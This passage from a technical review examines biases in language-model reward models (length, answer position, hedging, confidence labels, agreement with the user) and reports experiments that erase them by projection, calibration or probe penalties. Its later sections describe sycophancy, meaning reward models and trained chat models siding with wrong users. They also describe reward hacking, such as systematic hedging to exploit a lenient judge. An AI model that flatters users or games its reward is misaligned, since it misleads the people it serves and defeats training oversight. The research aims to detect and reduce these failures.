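where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, $\hat r$ is the network's prediction from length, and $\rho$ is their correlation. The first term gives the reward model a reason to keep the parts of quality that the preference labels support.

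With Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where annotators preferred the longer response, and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. In best-of-8 selection, the average length of the selected responses fell from 148 tokens to 125. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero correlation with length may be the wrong target, since people often favour detailed responses. Annotators preferred the longer response in 58% of their test pairs.

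### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Calibration has another problem, which comes from fitting one curve to the responses for all prompts. The covariance of score $r$ and length $\ell$ over such a pool has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, \ell) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r, \ell \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big),$$

where $x$ is now the prompt alone. The first part measures whether longer responses to the same prompt score higher. The second measures whether prompts with longer responses have higher scores overall. As Lamparth and colleagues stress, best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both operate within prompts, so only the first part affects what they favour.

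The two parts can cancel. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words that score 1 and 2, and another has responses of 300 and 400 words that score 0.5 and 1.5. The longer response scores one point higher on both prompts, but the pooled correlation between length and score is zero. A straight line fitted to all four points is therefore flat, and calibrating with it leaves the scores unchanged.

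Calibration can also create a bias. For example, the lengths could stay the same while both responses to the first prompt score 1 and both responses to the second score 2. Length then has no effect on score within either prompt, but the fitted line rises by 0.004 points per word. Subtracting that line puts the longer response to each prompt 0.4 points below the shorter one.

Fein and colleagues compared projection with calibration in best-of-64 selection. A small chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote the responses to prompts from GSM8K and from AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended instructions. For AlpacaEval, they estimated a new length direction from 293 prompts by contrasting the two longest and two shortest of the 64 responses to each, then tested both methods on 512 other prompts. The longest and shortest responses also differ in content, so this direction is a less pure measure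 of length than one estimated from deliberately padded answers. The table gives the average within-prompt correlation between score and length.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval: original | Projection | Calibration | GSM8K: original | Projection | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.297 | −0.005 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.146 |
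| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 0.022 | −0.007 | 0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | −0.005 | −0.008 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | −0.024 | −0.013 | 0.074 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.096 |

On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the mean absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlation within prompts grew slightly and changed sign in three models. Projection brought the correlation closer to zero in all five models. Fein and colleagues report the same result for all five on GSM8K, but in their data Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation moved slightly further from zero, from −0.005 to −0.008, both too small to matter.

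Even a modest correlation between score and length can make the selected response noticeably longer when there are many candidates. If scores and lengths are jointly normal within a prompt, the highest-scoring of 64 responses is longer than average by about 2.3 standard deviations times the correlation. DeBERTa's original correlation of 0.297 on GSM8K would therefore add about 0.7 standard deviations of length, while a correlation of 0.01 would add about 0.02.

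Fein and colleagues also checked whether the repaired models chose better responses. They used the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which estimates how often a judge model would prefer one set of responses to another if their lengths were equal. Responses chosen after projection had a win rate against those chosen by the unrepaired model of 54.4% for DeBERTa and between 51.5% and 51.8% for the three Skywork models. The win rate for AllenAI-Llama-8B was 46.2%, significantly worse than no repair. Projection also reduced this model's accuracy on RewardBench2, so its length direction probably carries some useful signal on open-ended prompts.

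The gains for the Skywork models are small, and the metric may overcorrect for length. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4's concise answers had a win rate of 35.2% on this metric but 10.8% in human judgements.

Accuracy on GSM8K avoids this problem. Projection raised the average accuracy of the selected solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the net gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, which is unsurprising because they had almost no length bias among these solutions. They had penalised deliberate padding, but the lengths here varied naturally. Calibration lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 3.6 points. A developer should therefore measure length bias on the kind of comparison that the reward model will make.

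### Answer position

The position of the chosen answer in a multiple-choice question is a feature with four values, A to D, so erasing it usually takes more than one direction but never more than three. Fein and colleagues computed a direction for each of the four positions, made the set orthogonal with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, and projected it out. If all four positions are equally common, the fourth direction is a linear combination of the other three, and a developer should drop it. Otherwise, the procedure would rescale the leftover rounding error to length one, and the projection would remove an arbitrary direction.

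To measure the bias, they placed the correct option in each of the four positions and took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. A reward model without position bias would have a standard deviation close to zero. They used four question sets: a multiple-choice version of GSM8K called GSM8K-MC, exam questions from MMLU, factual questions with plausible wrong answers from PlausibleQA, and varied reasoning tasks from BigBench. The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points before and after projection.

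| Question set | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC | 27.7 → 4.3 | 10.8 → 7.9 | 7.6 → 7.7 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 17.2 → 16.0 |
| MMLU | 15.0 → 7.7 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 1.4 → 1.5 |
| PlausibleQA | 26.7 → 2.7 | 10.8 → 8.0 | 5.9 → 5.9 | 9.2 → 6.8 | 14.3 → 13.5 |
| BigBench | 19.8 → 10.9 | 6.1 → 7.5 | 3.8 → 3.8 | 2.4 → 2.2 | 6.1 → 6.9 |

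Fein and colleagues classify position bias as tractable, but the large improvements are all in DeBERTa. The spread fell significantly in 9 of the 20 cases, including all four for DeBERTa and none for Skywork-Llama-8B or Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. A linear classifier's AUC for position before the direction was removed did not predict where the spread would fall, since it was almost the same in DeBERTa and Skywork-Llama-8B.

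The pattern was similar when they listed the options in a sentence and measured the accuracy gap between having the correct option first and having it last. On GSM8K, projection reduced the gap from 37.2 points to 8.7 in DeBERTa, which favoured the last option, but only from 24.3 to 19.1 in Skywork-Llama-8B, which favoured the first. On MMLU, projection widened the gap in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B from 3.3 points to 5.5.

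The results may be weak because the spread in accuracy combines two effects. A reward model may add a fixed bonus to any response that chooses A, which projection can remove. It may also be worse at recognising the correct option in some positions, and equalising the average scores of the four positions would not fix that. Counting how often the model picks each position when it is wrong would help separate the two effects.

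Position directions can also carry other information. In one Skywork model, removing them cut the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses on RewardBench2 from 20.2 points to 11.9, though accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points in any of the three Skywork models. The smaller gap would not matter much for best-of-N selection, which depends only on the ranking. In reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model, it would make the score advantage of better responses smaller relative to the penalty, so the developer would need to rescale the scores or lower the penalty.

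## Hedging and stated confidence

A response can express doubt through its wording ("I'm not entirely sure, but…") or through an explicit label such as "confidence: low". Either can help readers tell when an answer may be wrong. Expressed doubt should therefore still affect a repaired reward model's score, but how it does so should depend on whether the answer is correct.

A model's wording and its confidence ratings need separate tests, because an edit that changes one may not change the other. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. When the clues left two boxes possible, the model expressed certainty in 14% of cases if it could choose its own wording, in 27% if it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% if it had to rate its confidence from 1 to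 5. They then identified 20 internal features that made the model more likely to use words like "might", and tripled their activation. This fixed 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. The model gave the top rating an average probability of 95% in those cases, so the ratings may have been too extreme for the edit to change.

### Removing the penalty for hedging

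Fein and colleagues tested hedging on the same four question sets they used for answer position. The reward models were far from the ideal ranking described earlier, which puts even a hedged correct answer above any incorrect one. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time, scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one on 73.5% of GSM8K-MC questions.

The first column of figures below gives the accuracy a model loses when the correct answer is hedged and the incorrect one is not. The other two show how often the model scores the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version, one for questions where it ranks the unhedged answers correctly and one for questions where it does not. All figures are averages over the four question sets.

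| Reward model | Accuracy lost to hedging (points), before → after | Direct version preferred, model ranks correctly (%) | Direct version preferred, model ranks wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 69.8 → 59.2 | 54.0 → 40.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 94.7 → 71.8 | 74.0 → 33.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 97.9 → 64.6 | 94.3 → 38.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 96.6 → 67.7 | 91.5 → 48.1 |
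| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 98.8 → 63.2 | 90.7 → 38.6 |

Projecting out one direction removed nearly all of the penalty in the four newer models. Their accuracy on unhedged answers, inferred from the penalties and the accuracies on hedged answers, changed by less than a point. DeBERTa's negative penalty is less encouraging, because its accuracy on unhedged answers fell by about four points from a level already close to chance.

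The middle column shows that the repair also made the newer models favour unnecessary hedges more often. When these models could identify the correct answer, they preferred its direct version in 85–100% of cases before the repair, depending on the question set, but in only 55–77% afterwards.

However, before the projection, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version almost as often on questions it ranked wrongly as on those it ranked correctly. The difference between the two rates grew from about 4 points to 26 after the projection.

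A uniform shift in the scores could produce this pattern. Every hedged answer begins with the same phrase, so the projection probably changes the score gap between the hedged and direct versions by a similar amount on every question. Suppose the average penalty for hedging is 5 points when the model ranks the question correctly and 3 points when it does not, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. The model then prefers the direct version 99% of the time in the first case and 93% in the second. If the projection reduces both penalties by 4 points, the rates fall to 69% and 31%. A half-strength projection would give 93% and 69%, keeping more of the wanted preference for directness but also more of the bias. Fein and colleagues tried only full strength for hedging, so nobody knows whether a weaker edit would have been a better compromise.

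Their detailed results are also somewhat less favourable than their summary, which says that after the projection, models prefer hedged answers on questions they get wrong. On the GSM8K-MC questions they got wrong, Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the direct version of the correct answer 60.8% of the time, and Skywork-Llama-8B 50.8%. A second comparison used two versions of an incorrect answer, where the hedged one should always score higher. It did so less than half the time in 6 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, including all four for DeBERTa. Not every model started with a bias against hedging wrong answers. On PlausibleQA, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time even before the projection.

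If a judge rewards hedges too readily, a model can also exploit it by hedging systematically. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to caption images, includes a safeguard against this. The safeguard counts words such as "possibly" and "appears", allows more of them in longer captions, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one over the limit, so five excess hedges cut the reward by 39%.

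### Hedging on other prompts and the range of scores

Fein and colleagues tested whether the hedging direction responds to more than the one opening phrase in the pairs. They applied the projection on RewardBench2 and collected 257 cases in which it changed which response a reward model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in each response from 1 to 10, without being told which one the repaired model had chosen. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the others 2.40, so the direction also picks up other expressions of doubt, although the difference is modest. Average accuracy on the benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

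The projection had a much larger effect on the size of the scores in one Skywork model, where the average gap between preferred and rejected responses fell from 20.2 points to 5.2. The model is probably Skywork-Llama-8B, because its gap was the largest relative to the spread of the scores, as one would expect of the most accurate model. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy barely changed, from 89.4% to 89.3%.

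The confidence interval around the average gap narrowed by nearly the same factor as the gap itself, so the projection mostly rescaled the scores. A direction that tracked only hedging should not account for so much of the variation in scores on ordinary prompts. This direction probably also carried information about general quality, which other directions duplicated well enough to preserve the ranking. As with the position directions, the smaller gap would matter for reinforcement learning but hardly for best-of-N selection.

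### Erasing a preference for confidence labels

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models also favour high stated confidence. They appended a random confidence score, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10, to responses from RewardBench. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even if annotators had rejected the response. Chat models trained with human feedback also gave confidence ratings concentrated near the top of the scale, while the ratings from their earlier versions varied more.

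Fein and colleagues used the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers, because some models favoured particular numbers. They recorded which label gave the correct answer its highest score, and whether the reward model had ranked that answer first without a label. They used the rank correlation between these two results to measure whether the model favours confident labels on questions it can answer. As they describe it, the test attaches labels only to correct answers, so it does not directly measure whether a model penalises confidence in wrong ones.

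They then computed a direction for each of the three labels and projected out all three directions at several strengths. The correlations have 95% margins of error of at most 0.009.

| Reward model | No erasure | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
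| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full erasure more than doubled the correlation in both Qwen models but cut it by more than half in the two Llama models, which had the highest correlations before erasure. Fein and colleagues suggest that the direction in a strongly biased model mostly encodes an indiscriminate preference for confidence, while in a better calibrated model it also encodes information about whether the answer is right.

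Two simplified cases show how this would affect the best strength. Each cell below gives the score for "high" minus the score for "low", first on a question the model gets right and then on one it gets wrong. In the first case, the erased direction adds 4 points for "high" on every question, and another direction adds 1 point if the model is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. In the second, the erased direction adds 3 points if the model is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong.

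| What the erased direction carries | No erasure | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant bonus | 5 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 / −3 |
| Information about correctness | 3 / −1 | 1.5 / −0.5 | 0 / 0 | −1.5 / 0.5 |

If the direction carries a constant bonus for "high", the model prefers "high" on every question until full erasure (α = 1) reveals the information held elsewhere. At α = 1.5 it prefers "low" on every question, so its choice is uninformative again. Skywork-Qwen-8B roughly follows this pattern. If the direction itself carries the information, half-strength erasure does no harm and full erasure removes all the information. The Llama models look more like this second case, but their correlations are still positive at α = 1 and close to zero, rather than clearly negative, at α = 1.5. Their directions therefore probably carry both a constant bonus and information,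 so the bias is partially entangled.

Five models are too few to establish this explanation. The two best calibrated models are also the only two built on Llama, so the cause could be the underlying model rather than its calibration. Rounding error may also have affected the results, because the last of the three label directions may be redundant, as with answer position.

Fein and colleagues also write that every model improves significantly at some erasure strength, but Skywork-Llama-8B gains only 0.003 at α = 0.5, well within the margin of error. A developer should choose the strength on one set of questions, including no erasure as an option, and measure the improvement on another set.

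### Whether confidence and correctness share a direction

Research on chat models gives some idea of how entangled the two signals are likely to be. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a difference-of-means direction for expressed doubt in three chat models by comparing activations on the questions a model had answered with the most and the least doubt. Adding the direction made answers more doubtful and subtracting it made them more assertive, including on datasets that were not used to find it. Because the two groups contained different questions, the direction may also reflect question difficulty.

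The doubt a model expressed was only loosely related to its underlying uncertainty. Ji and colleagues measured that uncertainty by sampling several answers and checking how much their meanings varied. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two had a correlation of 0.59 on one set of factual questions, 0.38 on a second and 0.05 on a third. They then steered each response according to the mismatch, adding more doubt when the sampled answers varied but the wording was confident. In this model, the average share of confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, while refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

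Random vectors of similar size produced part of the improvement. On TriviaQA, the uncertainty direction lowered the rate of confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 19.0%, and random vectors lowered it to 20.1%. The direction mattered more on the other two question sets, where random vectors achieved only about 35–40% of the improvement.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared directions for stated confidence and actual accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B. When they estimated each direction by regression, the cosine similarity between them stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Erasing confidence by projection could still affect correctness, because projection removes the difference of means, which can point in a different direction from the one found by regression.

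Miao and Ungar also computed the confidence and correctness directions as differences of means, and these overlapped more. Their cosine reached 0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, and −0.63 when it did both in one response. If the cosine were negative in a reward model whose head favoured confidence, removing the confidence direction would raise the average reward for correctness. If the cosine were positive, removing it would lower that reward. The overlap can therefore depend on the response format, so a developer should measure it on responses like those the reward model will score.

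Stated confidence may also reflect a model's willingness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked chat models to answer a question and rate their confidence, then later to decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. In four models on two question sets, verbal confidence labels separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.65. For every model and question set, the labels predicted the decision to abstain better, with an AUC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. Answer-token probabilities predicted correctness better than the labels did, with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80. In two Gemma models, the activation components for the later decision and for correctness were roughly perpendicular. Stated confidence may therefore be only weakly linked to correctness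 in the chat responses used to train a reward model, so the reward model may learn little about when confidence is justified.

### Teaching a reward model when confidence is justified

Projection can reveal a link between confidence and correctness that the reward model already has, but it cannot create one. Leng and colleagues tried to create one by retraining. They made four copies of each preference pair's responses, giving both the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ a high score $h$ and a low score $l$. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model $R$ to minimise the average of

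$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term rewards high confidence in chosen responses, and the second rewards low confidence in rejected ones. This needs no new human labels, but it treats the annotators' preference as a substitute for correctness.

Their second method leaves the reward model unchanged. During reinforcement learning, it removes the confidence rating from a response, scores the rest as $\hat r$, and computes

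$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If a response scores one point above average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. If it scores one point below average, the adjustments are reversed. Any confident response to a prompt that generally produces high scores would therefore earn a bonus, whether or not it is correct.

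Leng and colleagues evaluated both methods partly by calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy. For Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA questions without written reasoning, the error was 0.173 after ordinary reinforcement learning, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted score. Accuracy was slightly higher with either method. For Mistral-7B, the error fell from 0.177 to 0.116 with the retrained reward model and 0.131 with the adjusted score, but accuracy also fell by one to two points.

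Calibration error can also fall because a model answers more questions correctly. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Llama3-8B's accuracy and lowered its calibration error on four of the six datasets when it answered directly, although Leng and colleagues describe such training as harmful to calibration. Neither repair helped much on GSM8K without written reasoning, where overconfidence was worst. Llama3-8B was right only about 11% of the time there, and its calibration error fell from 0.884 to 0.839 with the retrained reward model and to 0.803 with the adjusted score.

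## Sycophancy in reward models

Agreement with the user is harder to treat as a bias than length or hedging. The reply "Yes, the answer is 12" deserves a high score if the user is right and a low one if the user is wrong.

Reward models may also learn to favour agreement from human preference data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far responses endorsed the user's claims in three sets of such data. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. The order was reversed in votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, with 14.2 points for valid factual claims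 and 23.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that data with many valid claims can reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

### How often reward models side with a wrong user

Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy on the four question sets they had used for hedging. They added a user's proposed answer to each question, then checked whether the reward model gave its highest score to a reply that agreed. Their main results include only the questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so uncertainty about the answer can't explain a high score for agreeing with a wrong user.

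| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user (%) | Sides with a right user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |

The ideal values are 0 and 100. DeBERTa had ranked the right answer first on every one of these questions, yet it stopped ranking it first 40% of the time when the user endorsed it (second column). Adding a sentence to the prompt seems to disturb DeBERTa's ranking whatever the sentence says, so its 63.3% probably overstates its preference for agreement. AllenAI-Llama-8B kept nearly every right answer that the user endorsed, so its 58.3% seems to reflect a real preference for agreement. A control in which the user adds a sentence without proposing an answer would separate the effect of agreement from the effect of the added text.

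Fein and colleagues call the behaviour in the table's second column progressive sycophancy, but when they report their repair, they use the same name for the share of questions on which the model is wrong by itself and moves to the right answer once the user suggests it. They also call this share the help rate, and the rate of siding with a wrong user the cave rate. The help rate is closer to the term's original meaning in the benchmark SycEval, which counts changes from an incorrect answer to a correct one (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Blame The Preferences*). A reward model that ignored users completely would score 100% in the second column but have a help rate of zero.

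### What erasing agreement did

To find a direction for agreement, Fein and colleagues used pairs of replies to prompts in which the user proposes an answer. One reply in each pair gave the user's answer and the other gave a different one. They then projected out the resulting direction and measured both rates again. The table gives the percentages before and after.

| Reward model | Rate | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
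|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Cave | 86.9 → 78.5 | 55.3 → 56.9 | 58.4 → 57.6 | 68.7 → 64.6 |
| | Help | 61.1 → 24.6 | 27.8 → 29.4 | 43.9 → 27.9 | 41.2 → 34.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Cave | 75.6 → 88.7 | 50.0 → 36.2 | 26.5 → 23.2 | 55.4 → 52.4 |
| | Help | 96.3 → 27.6 | 82.6 → 37.2 | 70.1 → 27.5 | 78.0 → 19.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Cave | 51.0 → 46.9 | 23.9 → 22.3 | 11.7 → 11.0 | 30.5 → 17.7 |
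| | Help | 50.2 → 29.0 | 43.4 → 38.3 | 27.3 → 22.7 | 35.9 → 16.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Cave | 25.2 → 22.3 | 21.9 → 19.4 | 19.5 → 15.3 | 36.5 → 16.0 |
| | Help | 35.3 → 26.9 | 45.2 → 38.2 | 36.9 → 20.7 | 57.0 → 16.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Cave | 59.6 → 42.2 | 34.6 → 35.9 | 33.6 → 31.0 | 54.5 → 30.2 |
| | Help | 69.1 → 24.7 | 35.5 → 37.5 | 18.6 → 14.1 | 65.9 → 26.2 |

Removing the direction lowered the cave rate but also the help rate, so the cave rate alone is not enough to judge whether it worked. On BigBench, Skywork-Qwen-8B's cave rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, and its help rate fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On MMLU, AllenAI-Llama-8B's cave rate fell from 50.0% to 36.2%, and its help rate fell from 82.6% to 37.2%.

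The cave rate fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the help rate fell by at least four points in all 17. Both rates rose slightly for DeBERTa and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on MMLU. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K-MC, the cave rate rose and the help rate fell. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the cave rate fell from 44.0% to 38.4% and the help rate from 51.1% to 27.0%.

### Why the two rates fall together

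A toy model illustrates how this trade-off can arise even if the erased direction carries nothing but agreement. Suppose the score is

$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + \gamma\,A(x, y),$$

where $q$ is the model's estimate of quality, $A$ is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a fixed bonus for agreement. Take a question with two possible answers, and let $m$ be the margin by which the model's own estimate favours one of them.

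When the user proposes an answer other than the one the model favours, the model switches to it if the bonus $\gamma$ for agreeing with the user exceeds the margin $m$. The model caves if the favoured answer was right, and the user's suggestion helps if the favoured answer was wrong and the user's was right. With margins spread evenly between 0 and 2, a bonus of 1 gives a cave rate and a help rate of 50% each. Lowering the bonus to 0.4 reduces both rates to 20%, and removing it reduces both to zero.

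When the user favours the right answer and the model scores it higher even without the bonus, that answer wins by $m + \gamma$, which is positive for any bonus of zero or more. A developer who tested only these questions would see a perfect score before and after the repair, and would conclude that the repair did no harm.

Agreement is perfectly linear in this example, so a projection could remove it exactly. But agreement is harmful only when the user is wrong, and removing $A$ has the same effect whether the user is right or wrong. Sparing helpful agreement would require some sign of whether the user is right, which may not be represented simply in the activations. In Fein and colleagues' classifier test, described earlier, justified and unjustified agreement were only weakly separable in four of the five models.

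The actual projection did more damage than the toy model predicts. In the toy model, if margins are evenly spread, cutting the bonus reduces the cave rate and the help rate by the same proportion, even if the margins have a different range when the model is wrong. On MMLU, however, the projection reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's cave rate by 28% and its help rate by 55%. The cave rate also rose on GSM8K-MC, which lowering $\gamma$ could never cause in the toy model. The projection therefore probably changed the quality estimates as well. Some of the recorded caving may also be switches to an option the user never mentioned, because Fein and colleagues describe the measure as how often the model prefers the correct answer.

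One possible cause is that the choice of pairs tilted the direction towards correctness, as in the earlier toy example for length. Suppose that agreeing shifts the average activation by $a$, that being correct shifts it by $c$, and that exactly one reply in each pair is correct. If the user's proposal is right in a share $s$ of the pairs, the difference of means is

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = a + (2s - 1)\,c.$$

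If 80% of the proposals are right, for example, the difference contains $0.6c$. Fein and colleagues do not state the share.

A simple check would be to measure the repaired model's accuracy on questions without a suggestion. If the direction carries only agreement, accuracy should stay the same; a fall would mean the direction also carries something the model uses to judge answers. Fein and colleagues ran a comparable check on RewardBench2 for their other repairs but report none for this one.

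### Penalising sycophancy with a probe

An older experiment had a more encouraging result. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, left the reward model's activations alone and subtracted a penalty from its score:

$$\hat r(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\,S(x, y).$$

Here $S$ is the output of a linear classifier, or probe, applied to the reward model's activations, and it is higher for sycophantic responses. They trained the probe on 80% of 398 labelled examples and chose layer 16, where it classified 94% of the remaining examples correctly. They chose $\lambda$ so that, among responses to the same poem, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward.

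They tested the penalty on comments about poems. The chat model OpenChat-3.5 commented on each poem three times: after the user said they really liked it, after they said they really disliked it, and with no opinion given. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The positivity gap is how often a stated liking made the comment more positive than the neutral one, minus how often a stated dislike did. It is about zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 points for one that always follows it. For Starling-LM, a chat model trained with human-style feedback, these rates were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points.

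Papadatos and Freedman then used UltraRM, a reward model built on Llama-2-13B, to select the best of up to 32 comments. On 300 poems, the gap grew with more candidates under the original reward but shrank under the penalised one. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, the original reward already reduced the gap, and the penalty reduced it further.

So the penalty made the selected comments less responsive to the user's opinion. But Papadatos and Freedman did not test whether helpful agreement survived, and a test on poems could hardly show this, because a user who likes a poem isn't correcting a mistake. The tests of some later fixes have the same limit. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests reward models on flattering but wrong responses, and *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which builds its reward from a written rubric, compares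 ratings of identical text that the user likes or dislikes.

Papadatos and Freedman noticed that a probe trained only on matters of opinion would penalise any agreement, even with a user who says the earth is round. They therefore added 100 questions about whether a film review was positive, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. They used only reviews that Llama-2-7B-chat, a related chat model, classified correctly by itself.

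That filter probably limits what the probe can learn. Suppose it learns to compute $S = A - K$, where $K$ is 1 for the answer that the reward model itself considers correct and 0 for the other. The penalty then has these effects on a question with two answers:

| Reward model's own answer | User's answer | $S$ for the agreeing reply | $S$ for the other reply | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
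| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 | Discourages caving |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 | None |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | −1 | Discourages accepting help |

Such a probe would not suppress agreement on questions that the reward model can already answer, so it would pass a test limited to those questions. On other questions, it would still suppress help as strongly as caving, because it relies on the reward model to identify the correct answer.

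A formal analysis makes the missing information explicit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for the smallest change to a trained chat model that would stop training from making it agree more with false beliefs. The answer is again a penalty on agreement, but one that applies only to prompts where the user's belief is false. Its size for prompt $x$ is

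$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid A=1\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid A=0\big]}\right\},$$

where the averages run over the starting model's responses and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from that model. If every agreeing response scores one point more than every correction, the penalty is one point. If corrections already score higher, it is zero.

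Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score responses to many prompts that contained a false belief. For each prompt, 64 responses agreed with the belief and 64 corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so it doesn't reduce agreement with users who are right, but training then requires labels for which users are wrong. With reliable labels, a developer could often reward the correct answer directly. Shapira and colleagues cite Papadatos and Freedman's experiment as empirical support for a version of the penalty with a single $\lambda$. But that experiment applied its penalty to every response, and the poems involved no false beliefs, so it supports only the weaker claim that penalising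 agreement reduces agreement.

Some evidence suggests that reward models contain useful signals that their scores leave out. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that genuine and exploitative responses with similarly high scores were clearly separable in a reward model's activations, including in the paper's sycophancy experiment. It is harder to say whether such a signal would also identify users who are right when the reward model is wrong.

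### What would count as success

A successful repair would lower the cave rate without changing the help rate. Changing $\gamma$ alone can't do this, because both rates rise or fall together. The repair would have to either improve the quality estimates, so that the margins are wide when the model is right and narrow when it is wrong, or make the bonus depend on how likely the user is to be right.

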